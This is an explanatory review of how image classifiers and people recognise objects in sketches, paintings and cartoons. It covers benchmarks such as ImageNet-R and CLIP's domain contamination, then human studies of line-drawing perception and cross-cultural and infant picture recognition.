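# Sketches, paintings and cartoons as tests of abstract object recognition

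## What it means to recognise an object in a drawing

In computer vision, abstract object recognition means naming objects in images other than ordinary photographs of them. Such images, usually called renditions, include sketches, paintings, cartoons and embroidery, as well as photographs of likenesses such as toys and sculptures. Image classifiers are programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers test them on renditions to find out how much their performance depends on pictures looking like photographs.

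A sea turtle can appear in a photograph, a cartoon or a line drawing. The photograph shows a mottled shell, creased wet skin, light from above and a lot of blue water. The cartoon may keep the animal green, but it fills the shell with one flat colour, outlines it in thick black and makes the eyes three times too large. The line drawing is only a dozen pen strokes on white paper, with no colour, skin texture or water. All three keep the low shell, the flippers, and the way the head, shell and limbs join. Most people would immediately call each of them a sea turtle.

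Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, use the same animal to explain what can go wrong for a program. A person telling a sea turtle from a tortoise might check whether the shell is flat or domed, and whether the feet are fin-like or short and bent. But people mostly photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background alone predicts the answer rather well, and nothing in training on such photographs discourages a program from relying on it. This shortcut works on more photographs of the usual kind but is useless on the line drawing. Similarly, a classifier can come to depend on regularities of colour, texture and fine detail that photographs share (photographic statistics, for short) but drawings often lack.

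### Classifiers and their scores

An image classifier takes the grid of numbers that makes up a digital picture and returns a score for each class on its list. The class with the highest score is its prediction. The classifier learns the rule that turns pixels into scores from labelled images, called the training set, rather than having a person write it. It starts with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a training procedure changes them slightly after each batch of images so that the correct classes score a little higher. In this field the training set is very often ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled images, almost all photographs, in 1,000 classes.

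A convolutional network, one of the two dominant designs for image recognition, slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a pattern in a patch a few pixels wide, such as an edge or a speckle, and later layers combine these responses over larger and larger areas until the last layer produces the class scores. Wang and colleagues worry that if the early layers can already predict the label from a small patch of shell texture or water, the later layers can use that prediction and may never have to learn the shape of the whole animal.

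A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches that do not overlap. As *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) describes, it then converts each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for the patch's position, and feeds the results to a transformer along with an extra "classification token", which the network uses to produce its answer. The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, lets distant patches exchange information from the first layer onwards. Neither design has a built-in notion of outlines or parts, so a classifier has to learn any use of shape from its training images.

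To find out how well the training worked, researchers set aside other labelled images, the test set, and count the mistakes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write the error of a classifier $f$ on a test set $S$ as

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label, and the term in the sum is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If $f(x)$ is the highest-scoring class, this is the top-1 error. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct class is among the five highest. Accuracy on the test set matters only as an estimate of how the classifier will do on future images, and the estimate is good only if those images come from the same source as the test set.

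In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) write that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition. They relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which in practice serve as the test set, and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. They also found objects from more than one class in a third of the images. Top-1 accuracy is therefore an imprecise measure of recognition even on photographs. For example, one picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone, so a classifier that answers "desk" is marked wrong.

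### Domains and distribution shift

A domain is a group of images that share a source or a style, such as photographs or cartoons. A distribution shift occurs when test images follow different regularities from the training images. Domain generalization is the demanding case in which a model is trained on some domains and tested on another not included in its training data.

Image classifiers lose accuracy even when the test photographs change only slightly. Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set by following the original recipe, with photographs from the same site, Flickr, and from a similar period. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, and the best model fell from 83% to 72%. Sampling error can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 new images it is at most about one point either way. Overfitting to the old test set probably can't explain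 it either. Later models had more opportunity to overfit, yet the models with the highest original scores tended to lose slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder, and that classifiers are sensitive to small details of how the images are selected. The size of the drop is open to dispute. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) cite a reanalysis that corrects for a statistical bias in the new set and finds a drop of only 3.6%.

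A classifier's accuracy falls by between four and fourteen points on a new batch of ordinary photographs. That drop is the baseline for judging any loss on drawings.

### Why drawings were unfamiliar to ImageNet classifiers

ImageNet's makers told their annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", according to a 2012 account of the project quoted by Hendrycks and colleagues. This makes drawings useful for testing classifiers trained on ImageNet. A drawing of a sea turtle, for example, shows a class the classifier was trained on in a style that was rare in its training data.

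Hendrycks and colleagues therefore did the opposite of the instruction and collected 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 of the ImageNet classes. They tested ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with about 25 million parameters, on these images and on ImageNet-200, the ordinary ImageNet test photographs restricted to the same 200 classes. Its top-1 error was 7.9% on the photographs and 63.9% on the renditions. That gap of 56 points is several times larger than any gap the rebuilt photograph test produced. ResNet-50 still classified more than a third of the renditions correctly, compared with the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 classes, so some of what it had learned from photographs carried over.

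The instruction did not keep out every drawing. Some classes already had many renditions, including "triceratops", since nobody can photograph a living one. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained programs to separate photographs from renditions and ran them on ImageNet's training set. They estimated that renditions made up 0.4% of the images with a strict threshold and 1.2% with a looser one, or between 5,000 and 15,000 images. Volkov and colleagues checked the validation set by hand and marked 410 of 31,448 single-label images (1.3%) as renditions with no other special attribute. The two estimates are surprisingly close, given that their definitions differ. Volkov and colleagues include toys, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues go by texture and would generally class a picture that keeps its fine texture as natural.

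All ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested did worse on those 410 images than on single-label images overall. Scores dropped 9.8 points for EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, and 1.3 points for Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model (a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text). With so few images, the sampling error is roughly four points either way, so the smallest drops may be due to chance. And because all ten models were tested on the same images, their agreement is weaker evidence than ten separate tests would be.

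### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Many newer models learn from image collections that are not restricted to photographs. The best known are OpenAI's CLIP models, introduced in 2021, which learn to match web images with their captions. In CLIP, one network turns an image into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for text. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's list is similar to the list for its own caption and dissimilar to the lists for other captions.

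This procedure does not require a list of classes. To use CLIP as a classifier, a researcher writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a sea turtle" and "a photo of a tortoise", converts the captions into numbers, and picks the class whose caption is closest to the image. In this method, called zero-shot classification, the researcher supplies the written names of the classes but no labelled training images for the task.

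"Zero-shot" means that a model had no extra training for the task at hand, but its original training may well have included plenty of cartoon turtles labelled "turtle". Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their sorting programs to LAION-200M, a collection of about 200 million captioned web images used to train CLIP models, and found that between 7.9% and 13.9% were renditions. Even the lower figure means about 16 million images, some twelve times as many as in ImageNet's entire training set. Sketches are therefore a familiar kind of picture to a model trained on this collection. The researchers call this problem domain contamination, meaning that the training data contain images in the same style as the test images, even when no test image is duplicated.

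### Three meanings of abstraction

People who read these scores as a measure of abstraction may have any of three abilities in mind.

The most modest form of recognition is consistency across familiar styles. For example, a model trained on photographs, cartoons and line drawings of sea turtles might correctly label a new example of each. This is useful, and harder than it sounds, because the three kinds of picture have few pixel patterns in common. But the model could do it by learning a separate set of cues for each style and linking them all to the same label, without finding what the pictures share.

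Transfer to an unfamiliar style is more demanding. A model that has trained only on photographs and can still name the object in a cartoon must be using cues that appear in both media. These may be the object's outline or the arrangement of its parts, but they may also be something less interesting that the cartoonist happened to keep, such as the colours of a green animal on a blue background.

Recognising an object from very few marks is another separate problem, because the picture contains less information. A model whose training data includes millions of careful pencil drawings might still fail to recognise a turtle drawn in six strokes. An oil painting, by contrast, can be in a style new to the model and still be nearly as detailed as a photograph.

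A single accuracy figure can reflect any of these abilities, which made one of Hendrycks and colleagues' own results hard to interpret. ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network, had a top-1 error of 57.5% on their renditions. A version first trained on about a billion Instagram images, with hashtags as labels, had an error of 24.2%. Instagram users post a lot of art, and Hendrycks and colleagues conceded that, without examining the training images, they could not determine whether the renditions were a distribution shift at all for that model. The improvement would be an enormous advance if the styles were unfamiliar to the model, but it might only reflect consistency across styles it already knew.

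Averaging also hides differences between kinds of image. If a test has nine paintings or plush toys for every bare line drawing, a model that gains ten points on the paintings and toys and none on the line drawings will gain nine points overall. A reader could mistake that gain for progress on sparse drawings.

### The benchmarks and the question

Most of the evidence comes from four benchmarks. ImageNet-R, by Hendrycks and colleagues, contains 30,000 renditions, including paintings, origami, tattoos and video-game graphics. ImageNet-Sketch, by Wang and colleagues, has about 50,000 sketch-like images covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. PACS is divided into photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, so researchers can train a model on three domains and test it on the fourth. DomainNet has six domains: photographs, paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles from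 the game Quick, Draw!

Recent models do far better on such tests than ResNet-50 did. Their higher scores might mean that recognition no longer depends on the statistics of photographs, or that the models have learned the statistics of drawings as well.

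## Why a few lines can stand for an object

Without colour, shading or texture, a line drawing of a mug is mostly outline. The outer contour marks where the mug ends and the background begins, and other lines mark the rim and any creases, where two surfaces meet at an angle. The drawing also preserves the junctions, where lines meet, and the arrangement of the parts. Biederman (1987) points out in *Recognition-by-Components* that a cylinder with an arc on its side is a cup, but with the same arc across the top it is a pail.

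Junctions give clues to depth that a single line lacks. Where one blade of a pair of scissors crosses the other, the lines form a T because the front blade's edge continues and the rear blade's edge stops. Where two lines end at the same point to form an L, a surface very probably ends there too. Vessel, Biederman and colleagues, in *Effective signaling of surface boundaries by L-vertices*, describe this as the strongest constraint on extracting shape from an image.

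These remnants seem to be enough for people to recognise a scene. *Where to draw the line?* reports that people recognise line drawings of real scenes as quickly and accurately as photographs. According to the review *Characterizing internal models of the visual environment*, this is probably because the drawings preserve the scene's curves and intersections.

### Naming objects in drawings and photographs

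In experiments published in 1988, Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju showed people common objects for 50 to 100 milliseconds, either in professional colour photographs or in simplified line drawings of the main parts. In three experiments people named the object, and in a fourth they said whether it matched a given name. Neither kind of picture had a clear advantage. Responses to the photographs were 11 milliseconds faster on average, in a task where naming takes most of a second, but the error rate was 3.9% higher.

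Biederman and Ju also separated objects whose colour helps to identify them, such as bananas and forks, from objects that can be any colour, such as chairs and mittens. Colour photographs helped no more with the first group than with the second, which suggests that people don't use colour in the first moments of recognition. This was true even in the yes-or-no task, where people knew the object's name in advance and could expect a banana to be yellow.

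The experiments used isolated objects with clear edges. Biederman expected colour and texture to help when edges are hard to make out, and conjectured that people identify water, sand and snow mainly by their surfaces, since none of them has a shape of its own. So the experiments show that people can recognise many everyday objects without colour and texture, but not that they never use them.

### Which lines people need

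Biederman proposed that people recognise an object by breaking it into simple volumes, such as blocks, cylinders and cones, and matching their arrangement to memory. He called these volumes geons and proposed a set of about 36. In his theory, people divide the object at concavities, such as the inner corner where a mug's handle joins its side. The theory also assumes that people mentally continue a broken line if the pieces on either side of the gap line up. A gap halfway along a smooth line should therefore interfere little with recognition, while a gap at a concavity may hide the boundary between two parts.

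Biederman made two versions of drawings of 35 objects by deleting parts of their lines. In one, the gaps fell where people could fill them in. In the other, they fell at concavities, and the remaining pieces lined up misleadingly, so that the curve of a cup's handle seemed to run straight into its back rim. The second version was almost impossible to recognise, with a median error rate of 100%. Even people who had just seen the intact drawings and had five seconds to look at the second version failed more than 60% of the time.

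That comparison does not quite isolate the effect of removing junctions, because the damaged drawings suggested wrong parts as well as lacking the right ones. Biederman and Thomas Blickle therefore ran a test with 18 objects that avoided the misleading alignments. They removed 25%, 45% or 65% of the line, either around the junctions or in the middle of segments. When people saw drawings with 65% of the line missing for 100 milliseconds, the error rate was 54% if the gaps were at the junctions and 31% if they were in the middle of segments. With 750 milliseconds, the error rate fell below 10% in both cases.

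Junctions therefore help most when little of the line drawing remains and people see it only briefly. People can usually reconstruct a missing corner if they have most of a second, but they have much more trouble with lines that suggest the wrong parts. The results support the general idea that people recover parts from lines. They support Biederman's full theory less strongly because, as he acknowledges, none of the experiments tested his particular set of geons.

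### Reading scene categories from brain activity

Similar naming times don't prove that people process drawings and photographs in the same way. Walther, Chai and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the brain in *Simple line drawings suffice for functional MRI decoding of natural scene categories* (2011). Ten volunteers in a scanner viewed photographs of beaches, city streets, forests, highways, mountains and offices, along with line drawings that trained artists had traced from the same photographs. Each block showed eight images from one category for two seconds each, and runs of photographs alternated with runs of drawings.

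The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a decoder, to predict the category from the pattern of brain activity. For each image type, they trained it on all but one of the runs, tested it on the remaining run, and repeated this until they had tested it on every run. Random guessing among the six categories would be correct 16.7% of the time. The table shows the decoder's accuracy in five parts of the visual system, from the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual information first reaches the cortex, to two regions that respond especially strongly to scenes.

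| Brain region | Accuracy, photographs | Accuracy, drawings | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex (V1) | 24% | 29% | 0.47 |
| V2 and VP | 27% | 27% | 0.47 |
| V4 | 24% | 26% | 0.52 |
| Parahippocampal place area | 32% | 29% | 0.86 |
| Retrosplenial cortex | 23% | 23% | 0.76 |

All ten accuracies were modest but reliably above chance, and photographs and drawings did not differ significantly in any region. People who had seen the photographs first showed no advantage on the drawings, so they were probably not just remembering the photographs.

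The decoder could still have reached equal accuracy by using different information from each type of image, so Walther and colleagues trained it on one type and tested it on the other. Its accuracy stayed above chance in every region and in both directions, except in the retrosplenial cortex when it was trained on drawings and tested on photographs. Switching image types significantly reduced accuracy only in V1, again from drawings to photographs. With ten volunteers, though, the study could have missed other drops.

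The last column of the table, which is more informative, compares the decoder's mistakes on the two types of image, such as confusing highways with beaches. In the parahippocampal place area, the decoder tended to confuse the same pairs of categories in both, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation in V1 was lower and not statistically significant. Walther and colleagues conclude that the brain's responses to drawings and photographs become more alike at later stages. With only 15 pairs of categories, the rise from 0.47 to 0.52 is too small to be strong evidence, so this conclusion rests mainly on the two scene regions.

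These are scenes rather than single objects, and results in the region most associated with objects were not significant even for photographs. But *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* cites earlier findings that drawings of objects engage the same brain regions as photographs of them.

In a separate experiment, 13 people judged whether a briefly shown drawing belonged to the same category as the drawings before and after it. When Walther and colleagues removed 75% of the drawn pixels, removing the longest lines hurt accuracy more than removing the shortest, even though it destroyed fewer angles and intersections (70%, against 81% for the shortest lines). So these junctions can't fully explain how people recognize scenes. The long boundaries between large areas such as sky, sea and sand seem to matter themselves.

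### Lines as edges

An edge in a photograph is a step in brightness between a darker and a lighter area, and many cells in V1 respond to such steps. One explanation for why line drawings work, which Sayim and Cavanagh (2011) argue for in *What Line Drawings Reveal About the Visual Brain*, is that a drawn line triggers the cells that would normally respond to an edge in the scene. Later stages of vision then receive much of their usual input, even though the drawing contains only a small selection of the scene's contours.

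A pen stroke is a thin dark strip with white on both sides, so it makes two steps in brightness back to back, where an edge makes only one. Hertzmann (2020), in *Why Do Line Drawings Work?*, objects that the edge account leaves such differences unexplained, and notes that Sayim and Cavanagh acknowledge this gap. He adds that a picture made only of edges is as foreign to the natural world as a line drawing. Even if the brain treats a drawing as a set of edges, the account doesn't explain how the brain gets from those edges to a solid object.

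People are also selective about which edges they draw. In *Line drawings as a tool to probe edge sensitivity in natural scenes*, volunteers traced the edges they saw in photographs. They often left out strong shadow edges, but they traced object boundaries even where the contrast was very low and the instructions told them not to. A rule that draws a line at every large enough change in brightness would get both cases wrong.

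### A drawing as a scene under unusual light

Hertzmann proposes instead that people see a line drawing as if it were an approximately realistic picture of a scene with particular materials and lighting. He calls this the realism hypothesis. It starts with a recipe for turning a solid object into a drawing:

1. Paint everything in the scene matte white, which removes colour and surface pattern.
2. Turn off every light except one at the viewer's eye, like a headlamp.
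3. Work out how bright each visible point would be, ignoring light that bounces between surfaces.
4. Trace a black pen along the dark valleys of the resulting image, meaning the curves that are darker than the areas on either side.

The brightness at a point $\mathbf{p}$ on the surface is

$$I(\mathbf{p})=\frac{\mathbf{n}\cdot(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{p})}{\lVert\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{p}\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ is the position of the eye and $\mathbf{n}$ is a vector of length one pointing straight out of the surface. The formula gives 1 where the surface faces the viewer and falls towards 0 as the surface turns away. On a smooth ball, $I$ is 0 exactly at the visible rim, so the pen traces a circle. Shallower folds inside an object, such as the crease beside a nose, produce valleys that are dark without being fully black, and the pen traces those below a chosen brightness.

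The psychological claim is that the viewer's visual system reverses the drawing process, treating the black lines as the dark parts of a white object lit by a headlamp and inferring its shape from them. Few people have seen a scene lit exactly like this. But they are familiar with white objects such as bones and mushrooms, and with light from a torch or full moon behind the viewer, and they are good at interpreting new combinations of familiar materials and light.

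The hypothesis explains the missing shadows well. When the only light is at the viewer's eye, every cast shadow is hidden behind the object that casts it, so there are no shadow edges to draw. The same light darkens the rim of every smooth object, whatever its original contrast with the background. Hertzmann also cites a study in which recipes of this kind accurately predicted most of the lines in artists' faithful drawings of three-dimensional models.

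Cubes are harder for the hypothesis to explain. A white cube under a headlamp has flat faces of different brightness and no dark lines between them, yet people draw all its visible edges. Hertzmann suggests that viewers may take the outer edges for slightly rounded corners and the inner ones for painted marks or narrow grooves, or may have learned the convention. He doesn't claim that any of these explanations is conclusive. With so many possible explanations, it is hard to say what drawing would count against the hypothesis.

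His evidence that the ability comes from understanding real images is also informal. He gave line drawings to a program that estimates depth from a single picture and had been trained only on photographs and live-action video. It produced plausible depth maps for some drawings, especially street scenes, but often failed on others.

Supporters of the two accounts can agree that many lines in a drawing fall where a photograph has an edge, but they disagree about what the brain does with those lines. In a later paper, *The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception*, Hertzmann (2021) accepts evidence that edges are often the best predictor of where people draw lines, and argues that his hypothesis can explain it.

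### Drawings from six places

Lines might fall there only because a particular culture teaches people to draw that way. Endejan and Smith (2026), in *The Edge Statistics of Drawings from Around the World*, asked 30 adults in six locations to draw 50 common things. The participants ranged from Bora people in the Amazon rainforest to residents of metropolitan Japan, and their schooling varied widely. The researchers measured the length and direction of the line segments in each sketch, and how symmetrical it was about the shape's medial axis, a line running down its middle.

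Sketches of living things were less symmetrical and had a smaller share of long segments than sketches of non-living things. Sketches of man-made things were more symmetrical and had more horizontal and vertical segments than sketches of natural things. These differences held across cultures and levels of education. The sketches also matched photographs of the same things in some respects, though people were selective about what they drew.

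Endejan and Smith take the results as strong evidence of universal mental representations. A simpler explanation is that tables everywhere have long straight edges and people in all six places drew what they saw. The study is a conference abstract that reports no effect sizes, and 30 people is a small sample for six populations. The simpler explanation is just as important for image classifiers, because it means drawings share some measurable regularities with the objects.

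### Transfer without a concept of the object

Hendrycks and colleagues cite people's ability to recognize objects in line drawings as a reason for building ImageNet-R, and contrast it with classifiers' heavy reliance on natural texture. Some of what a classifier learns from photographs can still apply to drawings, even if it doesn't understand either as a person does. A filter that learned to respond to the curved edge of a turtle's shell in photographs will also respond, at least partly, to a pen stroke along the same curve.

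For example, Walther and colleagues' decoder, trained on V1 activity from photographs, could identify the categories of drawings at better than chance, though it had no concept of a beach and V1 is best known for detecting edges. Its success may not depend on edges alone, because V1 also receives signals back from later stages of vision, as *Scene Representations Conveyed by Cortical Feedback to Early Visual Cortex* describes. Hertzmann's depth program, which used no brain data, also transferred to some drawings, although its task did not involve naming anything.

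Edge statistics as coarse as Endejan and Smith's would improve a classifier's accuracy only slightly. If half of ImageNet-R's 200 classes were man-made, a program that could only tell man-made from natural would raise its expected accuracy from 0.5% to 1%. ResNet-50's much higher score must have come from more specific cues, though these could still be local pieces of contour rather than whole shapes. Shared edges should also help most with drawings traced from photographs, like those in the brain study, and less with cartoons that distort an object's proportions.

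## Whether people must learn to recognise pictures

The people who quickly named line drawings in Biederman's experiments had presumably grown up among picture books, signs and screens, so their speed can't show whether people recognise drawings without practice or learn to do it early in life. The answer affects whether it is fair to hold classifiers to the human standard, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

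What counts as recognising a picture is also unclear. Psychologists have shown people in many parts of Africa a drawing of a hunter with a raised spear, an antelope and an elephant. A viewer can name all three figures without seeing that the elephant is far away and that the hunter must therefore be aiming at the antelope, which requires reading depth and action from flat marks. Knowing that the paper only represents an elephant is a third ability. An animal, for example, can attack a picture of a rival without realising that it is a picture. ImageNet-R and similar benchmarks test only naming.

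### Convention or shared information

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that resemblance can't explain why a picture is a picture of something. One twin resembles the other without depicting him, and a painting of a castle looks more like other paintings than like a castle. He thought pictures stand for things much as words do, by belonging to a system of symbols, and that a picture looks realistic when its viewer is used to the system. If he is right, people have to learn to read pictures, though they may do so too early to remember it.

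The perceptual psychologist James Gibson came to hold the opposite view. The light reaching the eye from a scene has a structure, including the edges where one surface hides another, and people use that structure to find out what is in front of them. A picture can present some of the same structure, so a person who can recognise a real shoe already has most of what they need to recognise a drawn one. The psychologist John Kennedy extended this account to outline drawings, where lines stand for the edges and corners of surfaces. Gibson had once been less confident about outlines, and in 1951 called them "ghost shapes".

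Experiments can address part of the dispute. If drawn lines are arbitrary signs, someone who knows shoes well but has never learned the code should see only marks on paper when shown a drawing of a shoe. But Goodman's theory doesn't specify how much exposure a person needs to learn a code, so a beginner who recognised the shoe would weaken the theory without refuting it.

### A child who grew up almost without pictures

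In *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, Hochberg and Brooks (1962) studied one boy whose parents taught him the names of toys and other solid objects but never named a picture when he could hear. They kept most pictures away from him. They removed or covered the labels on jars of baby food, and he could play with a top that had elves on it only under strict supervision.

At 19 months the boy began to look for pictures himself. He caught a glimpse of a horse on the television in the next room and cried "dog". At about the same time he squirmed round in his high chair, pointed to a decal of some babies and said "baby". His parents could no longer ignore such remarks, so the testing began.

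The boy saw 21 pictures, one at a time, on small cards. They were line drawings and photographs of familiar things such as cars, shoes, dolls and keys. With one exception, the drawings of an object came before any photograph of it, so he couldn't recognise the photograph first and then carry the name over to the drawing.

His parents knew what was on each card and could easily have heard the right word in a toddler's babble, so Hochberg and Brooks gave the tape recordings to two judges who had not been in the room. The judges learned the boy's pronunciation from recordings of him naming the real objects. They then received eight possible names, which could occur in any order and any number of times, and had to identify the object he had been looking at from his answers alone. His answers included "car", "shoe", "dolly" and "key". Hochberg and Brooks counted only the line drawings that both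 judges identified correctly, and put the probability of such a result by chance at well under 1%.

The scoring was still rough. Some of the "shoes" the judges heard may have been the boy saying "thank you" when he was handed a card. During a later test both judges heard "Jody", his sister's name, because she had just come into the room.

Before that later test, the boy could look at picture books for a month, though nobody named the pictures for him. He then saw 19 new cards, two of which showed a wire cube he had received as a toy during the month. He immediately called one a box but was unsure about the other. Hochberg and Brooks would not have expected this pattern from an adult, and concluded that children may organise the lines differently even when they name the picture correctly. They also acknowledged that the order of the cards may have caused the poor second answer.

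One child can show that an ability is possible but not how common it is. This child had also seen some pictures. He often passed a Japanese print on a wall, saw many roadside billboards, and six times came across a picture book or a food label. Hochberg and Brooks reply that nobody had ever told him what any of these showed, so he had no chance to learn to link pictures with objects as he had learned to link words with objects.

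Their reply counts against the idea that children need lessons in a "language of pictures", but less strongly against the idea that they need exposure, since the boy may have benefited from seeing patterned surfaces and the occasional billboard. Hochberg and Brooks also leave open the possibility that picture recognition develops as a by-product of learning to perceive space. Many of the boy's objects were toys, so he may already have been using one word for a real car and a small model of it.

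The experiment tested only naming. It did not test whether the boy could tell which of two objects was nearer, or whether he knew that a drawn shoe could not be worn.

### Adults with little experience of pictures

Travellers' reports seem to contradict this result. Deregowski (1972), in *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, quotes a Scottish missionary in what is now Malawi, who found that people could not see the ox and the dog in a black-and-white picture until someone pointed out a horn, a tail or a nose. But he also quotes an account of an audience shown a picture of an elephant projected on a sheet. Those nearest the sheet fled, and the chief crept behind it to find out whether the animal had a body. These viewers evidently recognised the elephant at once, but didn't realise for a moment that they were looking at a picture.

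More systematic work gives little support to the idea that adults unfamiliar with pictures see only meaningless patches in them. *A Psychology of Picture Perception* (Kennedy, 1974) describes a 1930s study in which the anthropologist Siegfried Nadel showed photographs to two neighbouring peoples in Nigeria. The Yoruba made many wooden images and pictures, while the art of the Nupe was ornamental and depicted nothing. Both groups identified men and animals with little difficulty, and had no trouble even with a dark, indistinct photograph of a bush fire. They differed in what they said about the people in the pictures, such as how a man had come to be there or what he meant to do. Experience with images thus seemed to affect how people interpreted a picture more than whether they could name what it showed.

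Nadel used only photographs, so his result doesn't show whether people must learn to recognise drawings. Bovet and Vauclair (2000), in *Picture recognition in animals and humans*, report that Deregowski and two colleagues tested the Me'en, a remote Ethiopian population with very little contact with pictures, with drawings. The Me'en came to recognise them, but gradually and with considerable effort, and they seemed to find the task stressful. Kennedy suggests that they may have recognised details first and then assembled these into a whole.

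Neither philosophical position easily explains this slow success. If pictures were an arbitrary code, people could hardly work them out just by looking harder. But if a drawing offers the same information as a scene, it is strange that adults who know animals very well struggle to use it. Some of the difficulty may come from the unfamiliar task, since being questioned by strangers is stressful whatever the material.

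Recognising a picture also depends on knowing the object. Deregowski reports that adults from remote African villages seldom chose the wrong toy animal when matching one to a picture of a lion, but were likely to choose at random when shown a photograph of a kangaroo. This suggests that they first recognised the pictured animal and then looked for the matching toy, because a kangaroo's outline is distinctive enough to match by shape alone. Failure on an unfamiliar animal is therefore weak evidence about a person's ability to read pictures.

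Cartoons differ even more from photographs. *Understanding Pictures* summarises research in which literate and non-literate people in urban and rural Nepal looked at several kinds of picture. All the groups interpreted cartoons as easily as photographs, but they had trouble with pictures that relied on perspective and proportion.

Another possibility is that people read drawings easily only because they live among manufactured objects with simple, regular shapes. *A cross-cultural study of the representation of shape*, by Lescroart, Biederman and colleagues, tested this with the Himba, a semi-nomadic people of north-western Namibia who have few such objects. Participants looked at an array of 25 macaroni-like shapes and found the border between two regions, which differed in the shapes' curvature, in their width, or only in the combination of the two. The Himba responded in almost the same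 way as university students in California, treating curvature and width as separate properties. This suggests that this part of shape perception doesn't depend on living among manufactured objects, though the study didn't ask anyone to name a picture.

### Hudson's hunter

The drawing of the hunter comes from a test by William Hudson, who worked at the National Institute for Personnel Research in Johannesburg and published his results in 1960. His pictures used different combinations of three cues to depth:

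- **Familiar size:** an elephant drawn smaller than an antelope must be farther away.
- **Overlap:** a nearer hill hides part of the hill behind it.
- **Perspective:** the edges of a road draw closer together in the distance.

Hudson first asked people to name everything in a picture. He then asked what the man was doing and which animal was closer to him. He classed people whose answers took account of the depth cues as three-dimensional perceivers, and the others as two-dimensional perceivers.

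Researchers have since given the test to many groups in Africa. According to Deregowski, both children and adults from tribal populations had difficulty seeing depth in the pictures, and the difficulty persisted through most levels of education. Yet Kennedy points out that all of Hudson's groups, whether black or white, schooled or illiterate, identified the people and animals fairly consistently. The test is the best-known evidence that people have to learn to understand pictures, but its results are also rather good evidence that people can name what is in a simple outline drawing.

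Kennedy doubts that the test measures depth perception properly. The lines meant to show a road were so sketchy that many of Hudson's black participants took them for spears or a hole, which Kennedy considers reasonable readings. Some people gave the "correct" answer without necessarily seeing any depth, arguing from general knowledge that no one would attack an elephant with a spear, so the hunter must be after the antelope. Others told Hudson that the pictures were ambiguous and that he should say which view he wanted them to take.

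The setting probably made the task harder. A white official in South Africa took black labourers from their work, sat them in an office and asked them odd questions about small pictures. Some took up to an hour to reply. Kennedy adds that some of Deregowski's own participants thought their chances of a job depended on the results.

Deregowski tried to check the findings with tasks that relied less on conversation. In one, schoolboys and unskilled workers in Zambia saw a drawing of two squares joined by a rod and built what they saw out of sticks and modelling clay. Many of those whom Hudson's test had classed as two-dimensional perceivers built three-dimensional models. Cole and Scribner (1974), in *Culture and Thought*, conclude that it is wrong to speak of two kinds of perceiver, since the same person may respond to depth in one task and not in another. They suspect the type of response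 matters as much as the content of the picture.

Another check used a trick drawing of a trident whose prongs make no sense as a solid object. Zambian schoolchildren who had built three-dimensional models studied it for longer before drawing it from memory than they studied an ordinary trident. Children who had built flat models spent about the same time on both, presumably because the lines contain no contradiction when seen as a flat pattern.

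In a more direct test, people looked at Hudson's hunting scene with one eye and adjusted a spot of light, which they could see with both eyes, until it appeared as far away as a particular figure. A group of African workers, most of whom did not perceive depth in the other tests, placed the light at the same distance for the hunter, the antelope and the elephant. Three-dimensional perceivers placed it farther back for the elephant. This difference is harder to attribute to Hudson's wording, though people were still under the pressure of being tested. When the drawing offered only familiar size as a cue, neither group placed the light farther back.

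Some of these habits seem easy to change. Cole and Scribner describe a study of 24 young Temne mine apprentices in West Africa who had given two-dimensional answers. One group received eight hours of instruction in drawing with depth cues, and a comparable group received none. Three months later, the trained apprentices did significantly better than the untrained ones, including on new pictures. Cole and Scribner consider a single study of one population inadequate evidence, but the result fits Deregowski's view that understanding pictures takes some form of learning.

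Hudson's case that people must learn to recognise pictures is good for depth but much weaker for naming objects. He also found that non-literate African children who saw a picture of a man climbing stairs thought he was maimed, because one leg was shorter than the other. They easily saw a man but missed the convention, or the cue, that makes a bent leg look short from the front.

### Infants and the difference between a picture and an object

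Infants can't name pictures, so researchers measure how long infants look at them. Babies gradually lose interest in something familiar and look longer at something that seems new. If a baby who is bored with an object is also bored with its picture, the baby has probably noticed the similarity.

Bovet and Vauclair review several such studies. Newborns under three days old looked longer at real objects than at photographs of them, but showed no sign of noticing what the two had in common. By six months, babies could tell solid shapes from pictures, and familiarity with one carried over to the other. Twelve-month-olds recognised an object in an outline drawing after looking at the object for 30 seconds, but not after 15.

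Dirks and Gibson let five-month-olds with no experience of photographs grow used to a live face, then showed them a slide. The babies looked longer if the slide showed a stranger of the other sex with different hair, but not if it showed the same person or a stranger of the same sex with similar hair. They had transferred something from life to a photograph, but they may have been relying on little more than the hair.

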